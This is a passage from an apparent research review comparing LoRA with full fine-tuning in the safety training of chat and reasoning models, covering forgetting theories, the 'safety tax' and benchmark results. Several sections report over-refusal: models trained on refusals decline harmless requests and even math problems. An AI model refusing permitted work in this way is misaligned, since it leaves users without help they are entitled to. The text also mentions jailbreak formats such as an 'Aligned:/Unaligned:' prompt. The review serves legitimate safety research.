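The theorem about forgetting applies once the rank is high enough to represent the whole new task. Let the overshoot be the adapter's rank minus the rank of the new task. The fine-tuning loss is then close to zero, and

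base loss ≤ C × overshoot / d_base

plus a term that becomes negligible as the noise shrinks, where d_base is the intrinsic dimension of the old ability. The proof shows where the loss comes from. Training first uses the available rank to fit the new task. It can then lower the fine-tuning loss only by reducing the model's response to noise, and it reduces that response most by erasing the strongest directions of the old ability. Each surplus rank therefore removes the most important direction still left. If the adapter has enough surplus rank to remove them all, the outcome is the same as full fine-tuning.

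The table applies the bound to a new task of rank 1, with the three values of d_base that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used in their numerical experiments.

| Adapter rank | Overshoot | d_base = 118.5 | d_base = 15.5 | d_base = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01C | 0.06C | 0.83C |
| 8 | 7 | 0.06C | 0.45C | no useful bound |
| 32 | 31 | 0.26C | no useful bound | no useful bound |

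At rank 8 and an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.8C, which is uninformative because erasing the old ability entirely causes a loss of only about C. The actual loss can also be well below the bound, which is calculated as if every erased direction were as strong as the strongest. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove that the base loss is at least C times the overshoot divided by the ordinary rank of the old task, so any surplus rank does some harm.

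In the numerical experiments, no adapter rank kept both losses at or below 0.05 when the old ability had an intrinsic dimension of 1.2. A narrow range of ranks did so at 15.5, and a wide range did at 118.5. The theory therefore predicts that LoRA works best when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is spread over many directions.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman believe that safety training of reasoning models fits that description. They call reasoning "plausibly 'high-rank'" and suggest that instruction following has a lower dimension, which would explain why LoRA did not offer a good trade-off on a small chat model they also tested. But they did not measure the dimension of either ability. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it could explain any success by a high dimension and any failure by a low one.

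The assumption that the signals have no directions in common is more serious, because it rules out the interference that most needs explaining. In the two-dimensional example, the adapter changes the output for any input with a component along a. If half the length of a typical algebra input lay along the adapter's input direction, its output would move half as far as if the whole input did, even at rank 1 and without any noise. The theorem gives a loss close to zero at zero overshoot only because it assumes no such overlap. Questions about how to make a poison and questions in a chemistry exam may well share many directions.

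The model also consists of one matrix, whereas a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has hundreds. A transformer also has nonlinear functions and an attention mechanism that determines which earlier words affect the current one. An ability such as algebra depends on many of these parts working together, and nobody can identify a single matrix Θ that contains it.

### When both tasks use the same inputs

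A more recent theory allows the two tasks to overlap and follows training throughout, not just its end. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) studies a small neural network, the student, that learns to imitate two other networks, the teachers. The student has one hidden layer, and each unit in it responds to a particular pattern, or feature, in the input. The researchers first train all the student's weights on the first teacher's task, then freeze the hidden layer, attach a LoRA adapter to it and train on the second teacher's task.

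Both tasks use random inputs from the same distribution but differ in the features that their teachers respond to. A number c sets how similar these features are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. When the network has very many inputs, the course of training becomes predictable despite its randomness, and Marchetta and colleagues derive equations that give the error on both tasks throughout training. Simulations with 1,000 inputs, ten hidden units in the student and five in each teacher closely matched the equations.

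In their main experiment, LoRA forgot much less of the first task than full fine-tuning did and reached a similar final error on the second. It also learned more slowly at first, because the adapter starts from zero and must grow before it affects the output. Comparing the methods after the same number of steps could therefore overstate LoRA's advantage in retention, since LoRA might have forgotten less only because it had learned less. To avoid this, the researchers compared forgetting once each method had made the same progress on the second task. Comparing methods at equal safety in alignment experiments follows the same principle.

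LoRA lost its advantage when the student had trained on the first task for much longer. By then the student had become specialised, meaning that each hidden unit had come to match a particular feature of the first teacher. LoRA then reuses those units for the second task and forgets as much as full fine-tuning. Marchetta and colleagues argue that the unspecialised case is the more practical one, since developers usually stop training when a model performs well enough. It is uncertain whether a pre-trained language model is specialised in this sense, and the answer could differ between skills. If the theory applies to language models, freezing might help least with the skills that a model has practised most.

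With five features in the second teacher, performance on the new task improved as the rank approached five and then levelled off, while forgetting kept growing up to rank ten, the highest tested. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's linear model also predicts that surplus rank does harm, but for a different reason. In their model, surplus rank erases the old task's response to noise at the end of a long training run, whereas in the teacher model training covers a limited period and the tasks interfere directly. The agreement between two such different models makes the prediction more credible, and experiments on language models can test it by varying the rank.

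Without specialisation, both LoRA and full fine-tuning also forgot most when the tasks' teachers were moderately similar. Unrelated features interfere little, and nearly identical ones can serve both tasks, but when features partly match, training changes the directions that the old task uses. Marchetta and colleagues conclude that limiting an update's rank doesn't control how it is oriented relative to what the network has already learned.

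They tested that conclusion by choosing which parts of the network to protect. Before training on the second task, they ranked the hidden units by how strongly the first task's output relied on them, then kept the most important ones fixed and let the adapter change only the others. This greatly reduced forgetting for the same progress on the second task. Protecting the least important units, or units chosen at random, led to considerably more forgetting. Protecting the important units also reduced forgetting with ordinary fine-tuning instead of LoRA, so at least part of the benefit comes from knowing which units matter rather than from the adapter.

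The ordering held in a deeper network, ResNet-18, which first learned to recognise 50 classes of image and then ten more. Full fine-tuning caused the most forgetting, LoRA caused less, and LoRA with protected units caused the least. At every rank measured, the share of the ordinary LoRA update that fell on the most important parts of the network was about what chance would produce, so training had not steered the update away from them.

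The theory probably understates how much a chat model would forget, because the student has separate output weights for each task and the researchers select the set for the current task. When the student returns to the first task, it uses the original output weights, so only changes in the hidden layer can do harm. An aligned chat model has no such separation between tasks. The theory also has no counterpart to over-refusal, and it describes a network with only one hidden layer and no attention. Marchetta and colleagues warn against applying the theory's quantitative predictions to large models.

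### Why the size of the update matters

The remaining analysis concerns size instead of rank. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear classifier, which gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin of an example is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The normalised margin is the smallest margin in a dataset divided by the overall size of the weight matrix. If it is low, a smaller disturbance to the input may change the classifier's answer.

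Xu and colleagues assume that the fine-tuning examples are nearly orthogonal to one another and to the pre-training examples. The adapter's rank must be at least the number of classes in the fine-tuning data, and training penalizes large values in A and B. Their main results cover exact orthogonality, where the best adapter has no effect on the pre-training examples, so the classifier's scores for them don't change.

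The paper nevertheless reports forgetting, because it defines forgetting as a fall in the normalised margin. Let ρ be the size of the original matrix and Θ the size of the adapter's update (Θ is here a single number, not a task's matrix). When the fine-tuning data include all the original classes,

old normalised margin after training = old normalised margin before × ρ / √(ρ² + Θ²)

and the margin on the new task equals the best margin that any linear classifier could achieve on it, multiplied by Θ / √(ρ² + Θ²). An update one tenth the size of the original matrix keeps 99.5% of the old margin and achieves about 10% of the best new one. If the update is as large as the original matrix, both figures are 71%. At three times that size, the classifier keeps 32% of the old margin and achieves 95% of the best new one.

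A stronger penalty on A and B gives a smaller update, and above a certain strength the best update is zero, so the model neither learns nor forgets. Beyond the minimum rank, only the update's size affects the trade-off between learning and forgetting. This agrees with the two-dimensional example, where changing the update's strength but not its rank changed the output tenfold.

In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the old scores survive because the fine-tuning examples are orthogonal to the old ones, not because of LoRA. Full fine-tuning of a linear classifier would also leave the old scores unchanged if it used no weight decay, because each step changes the weights only along the directions of the fine-tuning examples. Xu and colleagues present the analysis as an explanation of LoRA's resistance to forgetting, but their theorems don't compare the two methods, so they give no reason to expect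 LoRA to forget less.

The normalised margin also differs from the alignment tax. In the exactly orthogonal case, forgetting can approach its maximum while the classifier still gets every old example right, so a benchmark that counts correct answers would show no loss. Xu and colleagues tested their formulas on features from modern image networks, but trained only the final linear classifier. In a language model, an adapter inside the network changes the features that later layers receive, so examples that start out orthogonal may not stay orthogonal during training. The theory also describes margins on the training examples, whereas a benchmark measures performance on new questions.

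## Experiments on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Training them on difficult mathematics, science and programming often makes them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Further safety training can restore the refusals, but it may damage the reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave this loss its name. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning scores from before to after safety training, the same calculation used for the alignment tax.

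### The safety tax under full fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training a Qwen chat model on worked solutions. They fully fine-tuned it for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests, paired with one of two sets of answers. In DirectRefusal, every answer consists of the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The SafeChain answers begin with long reasoning about the request.

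In the table, AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model also answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, and the last column gives the percentage of those answers that a classifier judged harmful.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
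| Qwen chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe on this test, but it lowered the reasoning score by 30.9 points, more than the earlier reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered the score by 7.1 points and left almost a third of the answers harmful.

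Two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on the same Qwen model lost about 15 points each on GPQA after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain, the one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate R1's answers) lost only 1 point, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost 8.1 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. LIMO's result doesn't fit the trade-off between safety and reasoning that Huang and colleagues describe, because the model got worse at reasoning without becoming safer.

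The size of the tax also depends on how researchers measure it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B. The two papers share an author, so the replication is not fully independent. After training, the model's GPQA score was almost the same as in the earlier paper, at 35.4, but its MATH500 score was 74.4 instead of 48.8. The smaller s1.1-7B did far worse. Its average over four reasoning tests fell from 57.8 to 18.5, and its MATH500 score fell from 81.4 to 10.2.

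The model's accuracy on these problems may have fallen from four in five to one in ten partly because it was refusing to answer them. Xie and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded to resemble dangerous ones. It refused none of them before safety training and about half afterwards, often with stock phrases from the training data. They say these phrases also explain why the trained model's answers to MATH500 problems share little wording with the original model's. If they are right, the model was refusing to do mathematics, and part of the measured safety tax is over-refusal.

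These experiments also used crude safety training, SFT on harmful requests alone. DeepSeek's more varied final stage of training for R1 raised most benchmark scores. In *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), safety training by reinforcement learning made the small model Qwen3-0.6B safer while its average reasoning score rose from 45.0 to 45.7. A reasoning model can therefore be made safer without a 30-point loss.

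### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether LoRA could avoid the tax while using the same refusals. They took three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and trained each on DirectRefusal with full fine-tuning for five epochs and, separately, with LoRA for ten. Both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. LoRA training therefore had twice as many passes through the data that could damage the model, although an equal learning rate doesn't guarantee updates of equal size.

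They measured safety on BeaverTails and about 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, using Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the answers. They measured ability on AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of short Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They also used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, stricter versions that test each program on more cases. The model answered each question eight times, and its score was the average share of correct answers.

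The researchers evaluated the model after every epoch and plotted safety against ability. Full fine-tuning produced safe models with weaker reasoning. LoRA produced models that were about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones and reasoned almost as well as the starting model. The results on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails followed the same pattern.

LoRA did not prevent every loss of reasoning ability. The best 7-billion-parameter LoRA models matched or slightly exceeded the starting model on AIME and the two stricter programming tests, but scored slightly below it on GPQA. They were also about 3 percentage points less safe on StrongREJECT than the fully fine-tuned models. At 14 billion parameters, the LoRA models were about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones but still lost a little reasoning ability, most clearly on AIME and the programming tests.

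Small differences on AIME deserve little weight. With 30 problems and eight answers to each, random variation between answers alone gives a standard error of up to about 3 points. Picking the best checkpoint also favours LoRA slightly, because it had ten checkpoints and full fine-tuning had five. Neither problem could explain a loss as large as the one Huang and colleagues found, but both make it hard to tell a tax of 2 points from none.

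Over-refusal is a bigger complication. Xue and Mirzasoleiman noticed that the fully fine-tuned model often refused programming questions. Their programming test software originally began each of the model's answers with a sentence announcing a Python script that solves the problem. This opening got the model to write code instead of refusing. But it also made models skip their usual reasoning, which put the other models at a disadvantage, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed it.

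They suspect that the opening sentence explains why a fully fine-tuned model scored surprisingly well on programming in earlier work by SafeChain's creators. If so, that model could still program and only needed the sentence to get started. LoRA's higher score without the sentence is still a real advantage, because users gain nothing from a skill the model doesn't use. But LoRA may have scored higher because it kept refusals from spreading to harmless questions, rather than because the frozen weights preserved programming knowledge that full fine-tuning destroyed. Scoring both models with and without the opening sentence, and counting refusals, would show how much each effect contributes.

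### Rank, modules and layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the 14-billion-parameter model at ranks 1, 4, 8 and 64, and found that rank 1 was enough. Reasoning differed little among ranks 1, 4 and 8, but was worse at rank 64, most noticeably on GPQA. This agrees with their theorems, which predict that a higher rank than necessary damages existing abilities.

Safety changed less predictably with rank. It fell markedly between rank 4 and rank 64, yet full fine-tuning, which has no limit on rank, was safer than rank 64. In the researchers' linear model, a higher rank can only help the adapter learn the new task. They suggest that intermediate ranks may be harder to optimise.

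The scaling factor is another possible explanation. With α fixed at 16, the multiplier α/r was 16 at rank 1, 4 at rank 4, 2 at rank 8 and 0.25 at rank 64. A larger adapter adds up more terms, which partly offsets the smaller multiplier, but the rank-64 adapter may still have learned refusal more slowly. Because the rank and the multiplier changed together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of rank. Repeating it with a separately tuned learning rate at each rank would help.

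The choice of matrices made less difference. Besides attention, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each word's representation separately. Adapting the MLP alone worked about as well as adapting both the MLP and attention. Within the MLP, the best single matrix to adapt was the up-projection, which expands the representation into a larger set of numbers. Adapting the middle layers of the network worked better than adapting other groups of layers.

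These results fit the idea that refusal needs only a small change in a few places. They don't show that the up-projection or the middle layers play no role in reasoning. An adapter there may do little harm because a weak change is enough to trigger refusal, even if those matrices matter for mathematics.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the interference explanation more directly by editing finished adapters. For each adapted matrix, they found the 64 strongest directions of the original weights and removed the parts of the update that lay along them. This lowered safety, so they scaled up the rest of the update to compensate. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the best edited adapter did better than ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on MBPP+, and slightly worse on HumanEval+. Penalizing the overlap during training also made no consistent difference. If the remaining loss of ability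 came mainly from interference with the strongest directions, removing the overlap should have helped more reliably.

### Results from 2026

A comparison by Xie and colleagues supports LoRA, though it has a flaw. They suspected that refusals written by other models damage reasoning because the wording differs from that of the model being trained, so they had s1.1-7B rewrite the refusals in its own words before training on them. They trained it by full fine-tuning and by QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each. They measured reasoning by the average score on four tests and safety by the average percentage of safe answers on three.

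| Training of s1.1-7B | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, original refusals | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, rewritten refusals | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| QLoRA, original refusals | 58.0 | 38.3 |
| QLoRA, rewritten refusals | 59.2 | 98.7 |

On the rewritten refusals, models trained with QLoRA scored 10.5 points higher on reasoning than fully fine-tuned models and were also safer. But the comparison is flawed because QLoRA used one fifth of the learning rate. Although QLoRA trained for 15 epochs instead of 5, its advantage may still come partly from the lower learning rate rather than from freezing the weights. A full fine-tuning run at that learning rate would have settled this.

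When trained with QLoRA on the original refusals, the model kept all its reasoning ability but became no safer. Its scores matched the starting model's to the first decimal place on five tests, one of which had 12,032 questions. Either the adapter had barely changed the model or it was not active during those tests.

Rewriting the refusals also recovered 30 points under full fine-tuning, with no weights frozen. This is likely because training changes the weights less when the model already assigns high probability to the answers it is trained on. That explanation would fit the theories in which the size of an update matters more than its rank.

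Lee and colleagues tested LoRA on DirectRefusal more broadly but did not compare it with full fine-tuning. They used rank-32 adapters on two attention matrices per layer in seven models, including the 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1 models that Xue and Mirzasoleiman had used. The Reasoning column gives the average score on AIME, GPQA, MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The next two columns give the percentage of harmful answers on StrongREJECT and on WildJailbreak, which includes prompts designed to trick a model out of refusing. The last column gives the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

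| Model | Change in reasoning | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −4.3 | 66.5 → 11.8 | 52.8 → 36.3 | 5.2 → 83.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.9 | 36.1 → 5.8 | 51.1 → 35.8 | 1.2 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 8.3 → 3.2 | 43.0 → 36.2 | 0.8 → 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.9 | 4.5 → 1.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 0.4 → 37.6 |
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | −0.9 | 82.1 → 82.8 | 51.6 → 50.5 | 0.0 → 8.4 |
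| R1 distilled, 7B | −1.5 | 63.6 → 33.6 | 53.2 → 50.2 | 1.2 → 43.6 |
| R1 distilled, 8B | −4.7 | 54.0 → 0.6 | 49.7 → 32.6 | 0.4 → 50.0 |

Most reasoning losses are small compared with those under full fine-tuning in the other studies. But the 8-billion-parameter R1 model, which became almost perfectly safe on StrongREJECT, lost 4.7 points on average and 7.5 on AIME. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost little reasoning ability but became barely any safer. Higher rank, a lower learning rate and different matrices could each explain why these results look worse than those of Xue and Mirzasoleiman.

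LoRA did not prevent over-refusal. Six of the seven models refused at least 32% of the harmless requests after training, including some whose reasoning scores had barely changed. Mathematics problems rarely sound dangerous, so a model can keep its score on them while becoming much less useful on other questions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's reasoning benchmarks would largely fail to detect over-refusal.

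The WildJailbreak results add a jailbreak test, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not run. With the adapter, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of StrongREJECT's plain requests but to almost a third of WildJailbreak's disguised ones. LoRA may not be the cause, because a model trained with QLoRA on rewritten refusals gave safe answers to 97.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts that Xie and colleagues used. The training data and the starting model probably matter a great deal.

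Another experiment by Lee and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that freezing weights doesn't guarantee a model will keep its abilities. They had one model write safety training data, including ordinary answers to harmless questions, and used that data to train a LoRA adapter on a different model of similar size. Training Qwen3-1.7B on data written by the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model lowered its average reasoning score by 22.6 points, close to the losses under full fine-tuning, even though all its original weights were frozen. Training it on data it had written itself lowered the score by only 0.5 points.

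### The negative result on a small chat model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found one case in which LoRA offered no good trade-off, when they used Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model without special reasoning training, and tested its abilities on instruction-following tasks. This result matters because most alignment training is meant to produce assistants that follow instructions, and few users need those assistants to solve competition mathematics.

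The researchers explain the result by saying that instruction following has a lower dimension than reasoning. But the model in this experiment also differed from those in the main experiments in its size and earlier training.

Small size alone is not a convincing explanation. Qwen3-1.7B is only slightly larger, and LoRA cut its harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 36.1% to 5.8% while lowering its reasoning score by only 0.9 points. Size may still contribute, since the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B lost 4.3 points. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that LoRA balanced safety and general performance better than full fine-tuning in safety training that was not specific to reasoning models. If this holds, the lack of reasoning training isn't a sufficient explanation either.

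The choice of benchmark is a stronger alternative explanation. Sun and colleagues also found that safety SFT harmed instruction following far more than general knowledge. Their result is consistent with a difference in dimension, but over-refusal is a simpler explanation. Qwen3-1.7B retained its reasoning ability well, but it refused 61.6% of the harmless XSTest requests after training.

Testing the 7- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models on instruction following, before and after LoRA, would help distinguish these explanations. If safety training damages a low-dimensional skill, the models should follow instructions less accurately even when they answer. If over-refusal is the cause, excluding the refused questions should remove most of the loss.

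## Experiments on safety training of chat models, and why two studies disagree

Two groups compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in the safety training of ordinary chat models and reached opposite conclusions. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Yutao Mou and colleagues at Peking University found that LoRA made models much safer with little loss of their other abilities. Sun and colleagues found that LoRA often made the alignment tax worse. Both groups trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the same learning rate for full fine-tuning.

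### Refusal training on jailbreak prompts

Mou and colleagues used about 4,000 examples from SafeEdit, a dataset of harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts. The examples cover 15 kinds of jailbreak, and GPT-4 wrote the safe answers. SafeEdit also includes an unsafe answer to each request, so the same data can supply the pairs that DPO needs.

The researchers trained each model by SFT and, separately, by DPO. For each, they tried full fine-tuning on the safety data alone, full fine-tuning on the safety data plus 12,000 general examples, and LoRA on the safety data alone. They did not try LoRA with general examples.

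The table gives the SFT results for the two models that both groups used. The WildJailbreak column shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by a version of Llama Guard, so lower is safer. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, starting model | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
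| Qwen, full, safety data | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Qwen, full, safety and general data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| Qwen, LoRA, safety data | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama, starting model | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Llama, full, safety data | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Llama, full, safety and general data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| Llama, LoRA, safety data | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |

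Full fine-tuning on safety data lowered Qwen's MATH-500 score by 10.8 points, while LoRA lowered it by 1 point. But LoRA also left the model less safe, with 7.80% of jailbreaks succeeding, compared with 0.05% after full fine-tuning. Linear interpolation between the starting model and the fully fine-tuned one gives a MATH-500 score of about 62.5 at LoRA's level of safety. The LoRA model scored 7.7 points higher than that, so its weaker safety probably explains only a small part of its advantage.

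The comparison is cleaner on Llama because both methods stopped almost every jailbreak. The LoRA model scored 13 points higher on MATH-500 and 1.25 points higher on MT-Bench.

Adding general data to full fine-tuning recovered some ability but weakened the safety training. For Qwen and Llama, the LoRA model was both safer and better at mathematics than the model fully fine-tuned on this mixture. LoRA's advantage was less clear for the third model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Jailbreaks succeeded 7.15% of the time against the LoRA model and 29.35% against the mixture model, but the LoRA model scored about 2 points lower on both MMLU and MATH-500.

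LoRA did lower some models' scores. Mistral lost 3.5 points on MMLU and 0.35 on MT-Bench. With LoRA, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 and 2.2 on MMLU, compared with 15.4 and 30.3 under full fine-tuning.

The DPO results are harder to interpret, because LoRA changed the models much less. After DPO on safety data, 29.40% of jailbreaks still worked on the Qwen LoRA model, compared with 15.95% on the fully fine-tuned one. LoRA kept 5.2 more points on MATH-500, but the straight-line correction reduces that lead to about 2.5 points, which could be chance on 500 problems. On Mistral, 40.00% of jailbreaks still worked after LoRA and 0.05% after full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned Mistral model lost nearly all its measured ability in mathematics and general knowledge, but because the LoRA model was so much less safe, the comparison doesn't show whether LoRA could avoid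 that loss at the same level of safety.

Freezing the weights can't alone explain LoRA's good results. When Mou and colleagues trained Llama adapters on 4,000 examples about finance or programming, general performance fell more than with the safety adapter. The starting weights were frozen in all three cases, so the result depended partly on what the adapter was learning.

### Why Llama's MMLU score fell below chance

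Lost knowledge alone can't explain Llama's fall on MMLU from 54.48 to 9.34. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed would score about 25. A score of 9.34 means that the model often failed to give a valid answer.

Mou and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the fully fine-tuned models frequently refused harmless requests. Refusing about 83% of the questions would have given Llama a score of 9.34 if it had kept its original accuracy on the rest. The actual refusal rate is unknown because they did not publish a count of refusals.

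The format of the test also contributed. An answer earned credit only if it began with the letter of the correct option, so a model lost the point if it explained its choice first. This rule may be why the starting Llama model scored only 54.48, when Sun and colleagues measured 71.07 for it. It could also explain the odd result in the table, where mixing general examples into the safety training raised Llama's MMLU score to 63.41. The general examples probably taught the model to answer in the expected form.

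Llama's other scores support this reading. After full fine-tuning by DPO on safety data, it scored 11.83 on MMLU, but its MATH-500 score was unchanged and its programming score fell by only about 1 point. Damage severe enough to erase knowledge of the 57 subjects in MMLU would probably have harmed mathematics and programming too. The model was prompted to reason step by step on the mathematics problems but to answer MMLU questions with only a letter.

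The training data may have made such prompts a particular problem. Many jailbreaks ask for an elaborate answer format. One example in the paper asks for an "Aligned:" response followed by an "Unaligned:" one. A model trained to refuse thousands of jailbreaks could become less likely to follow any unusual formatting instructions, including instructions to reply with a single letter. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to do so by rewording the same MMLU questions as ordinary conversation.

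The LoRA model was more useful because it avoided most of this over-refusal. But as with the programming tests on reasoning models, its higher score is poor evidence that freezing the weights protected the model's knowledge.

### Adding safety patches one after another

Developers usually repeat safety training as they discover new jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues imitated this by dividing SafeEdit's 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and introducing one group per training round. They compared LoRA using SFT with full fine-tuning using DPO, which they considered the best of their full fine-tuning methods on safety data.

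| Model and method | Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, full DPO | WildJailbreak | 40.05 | 33.45 | 22.90 | 21.35 |
| Qwen, LoRA SFT | WildJailbreak | 40.05 | 32.55 | 21.70 | 14.55 |
| Llama, full DPO | WildJailbreak | 18.30 | 12.30 | 10.70 | 8.65 |
| Llama, LoRA SFT | WildJailbreak | 18.30 | 10.80 | 5.75 | 1.50 |
| Llama, full DPO | MMLU | 54.48 | 53.26 | 52.87 | 44.65 |
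| Llama, LoRA SFT | MMLU | 54.48 | 54.06 | 53.54 | 53.70 |

LoRA made both models safer in every round. After three rounds, Llama's MMLU score had fallen by less than 1 point, and its MT-Bench score had fallen a little more, from 7.43 to 7.16. On Qwen, LoRA's advantage was in safety. The two methods preserved ability about equally well, and both ended within 1.2 points of the starting model on MATH-500.

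The experiment changed both the objective and the set of trainable weights, so it doesn't show that LoRA caused the result. SFT also stopped more jailbreaks than DPO in the single-round experiments, whichever weights were trainable. A fair test of successive patches would use SFT for both methods.

The results from training in rounds are another reason to doubt that the MMLU score measures knowledge. Full DPO on all the safety data at once reduced Llama's score to 11.83, while spreading the jailbreaks over three rounds left it at 44.65. The two models were similarly safe, at 6.45% and 8.65% on WildJailbreak. The 33-point difference between two schedules of the same method suggests that a fairly small change in training can determine whether the model answers in the required form.

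### The opposite result

Sun and colleagues compared LoRA and several other existing remedies with their own method, which projects safety updates away from directions important to general ability. The table shows their results for full fine-tuning and LoRA. The StrongREJECT scores are averages over two jailbreak methods, and higher means safer. Llama started at 56.59 on StrongREJECT, 67.28 on IFEval and 71.07 on MMLU, and Qwen started at 44.83, 64.33 and 73.50.

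| Training | StrongREJECT, full | StrongREJECT, LoRA | IFEval, full | IFEval, LoRA | MMLU, full | MMLU, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 97.27 | 96.62 | 57.12 | 51.20 | 70.00 | 69.07 |
| Llama, DPO | 97.66 | 87.35 | 41.22 | 58.99 | 66.21 | 69.64 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 99.87 | 99.93 | 43.25 | 16.82 | 69.00 | 61.21 |
| Qwen, SFT | 90.48 | 95.54 | 57.30 | 51.39 | 72.00 | 71.50 |
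| Qwen, DPO | 63.60 | 68.96 | 63.22 | 61.55 | 73.43 | 73.36 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 95.53 | 100.00 | 51.94 | 29.39 | 72.14 | 64.79 |

After SFT alone, LoRA scored about 6 points lower than full fine-tuning on IFEval in both models. Differences in safety do not explain this gap. On Llama, the LoRA model was very slightly less safe than the fully fine-tuned one. On Qwen, it was 5 points safer, but that would account for less than 1 point of the gap if IFEval kept falling with safety at the same rate as between the starting model and the fully fine-tuned one.

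After SFT, the LoRA models trailed the fully fine-tuned ones mainly on IFEval. On the other five general tests, they averaged only 0.5 points lower for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. Sun and colleagues reported no error bars, so differences that small don't show that either method is better.

With DPO alone, by contrast, the Llama LoRA model followed instructions much better than the fully fine-tuned one, and its lower StrongREJECT score explains only part of the difference. The straight-line estimate of IFEval at its level of safety is 47.8, which is 11 points below its actual score. The LoRA model also did slightly better than the fully fine-tuned one on the group's three other safety tests. On Qwen, the two methods were nearly tied.

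LoRA's worst results came from SFT followed by DPO. Llama's IFEval score fell to 16.82 and Qwen's to 29.39, both far below the scores after full fine-tuning. On GPQA, another test with four options, the Llama LoRA model scored 10.27, again well below chance. The starting model had scored 22.90, close to chance, so a loss of scientific knowledge could not have caused the drop.

Qwen's scores suggest that it refuses too much. It scored a perfect 100.00 on StrongREJECT and got no SimpleQA questions right. Llama's results are more puzzling. After training, its refusal rate rose to 80.80% on toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, but fell from 89.85% to 58.05% on requests that invite stereotyping. It also refused fewer of the plainly unsafe requests in XSTest than before. A model that had simply learned to refuse everything would have scored close to 100 on all three.

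Some of Llama's answers may have been incoherent instead. Incoherent text would earn no credit on SimpleQA or GPQA and would break most of the instructions in IFEval. It would score well on StrongREJECT, which gives a high safety score to any answer that wouldn't help someone with harmful intentions. A judge looking for refusals, however, might not count it as one. The model still scored 61.21 on MMLU, so this can't have happened on every kind of question. Reading a sample of its answers would show whether it was refusing, rambling or getting the format wrong.

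### The two set-ups side by side

The appendices of the two papers reveal many differences in training and testing.

| Setting | Mou and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | About 4,000 jailbreak prompts from SafeEdit | 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF |
| Source of safe answers | GPT-4, with manual corrections | GPT-4o-mini refusals |
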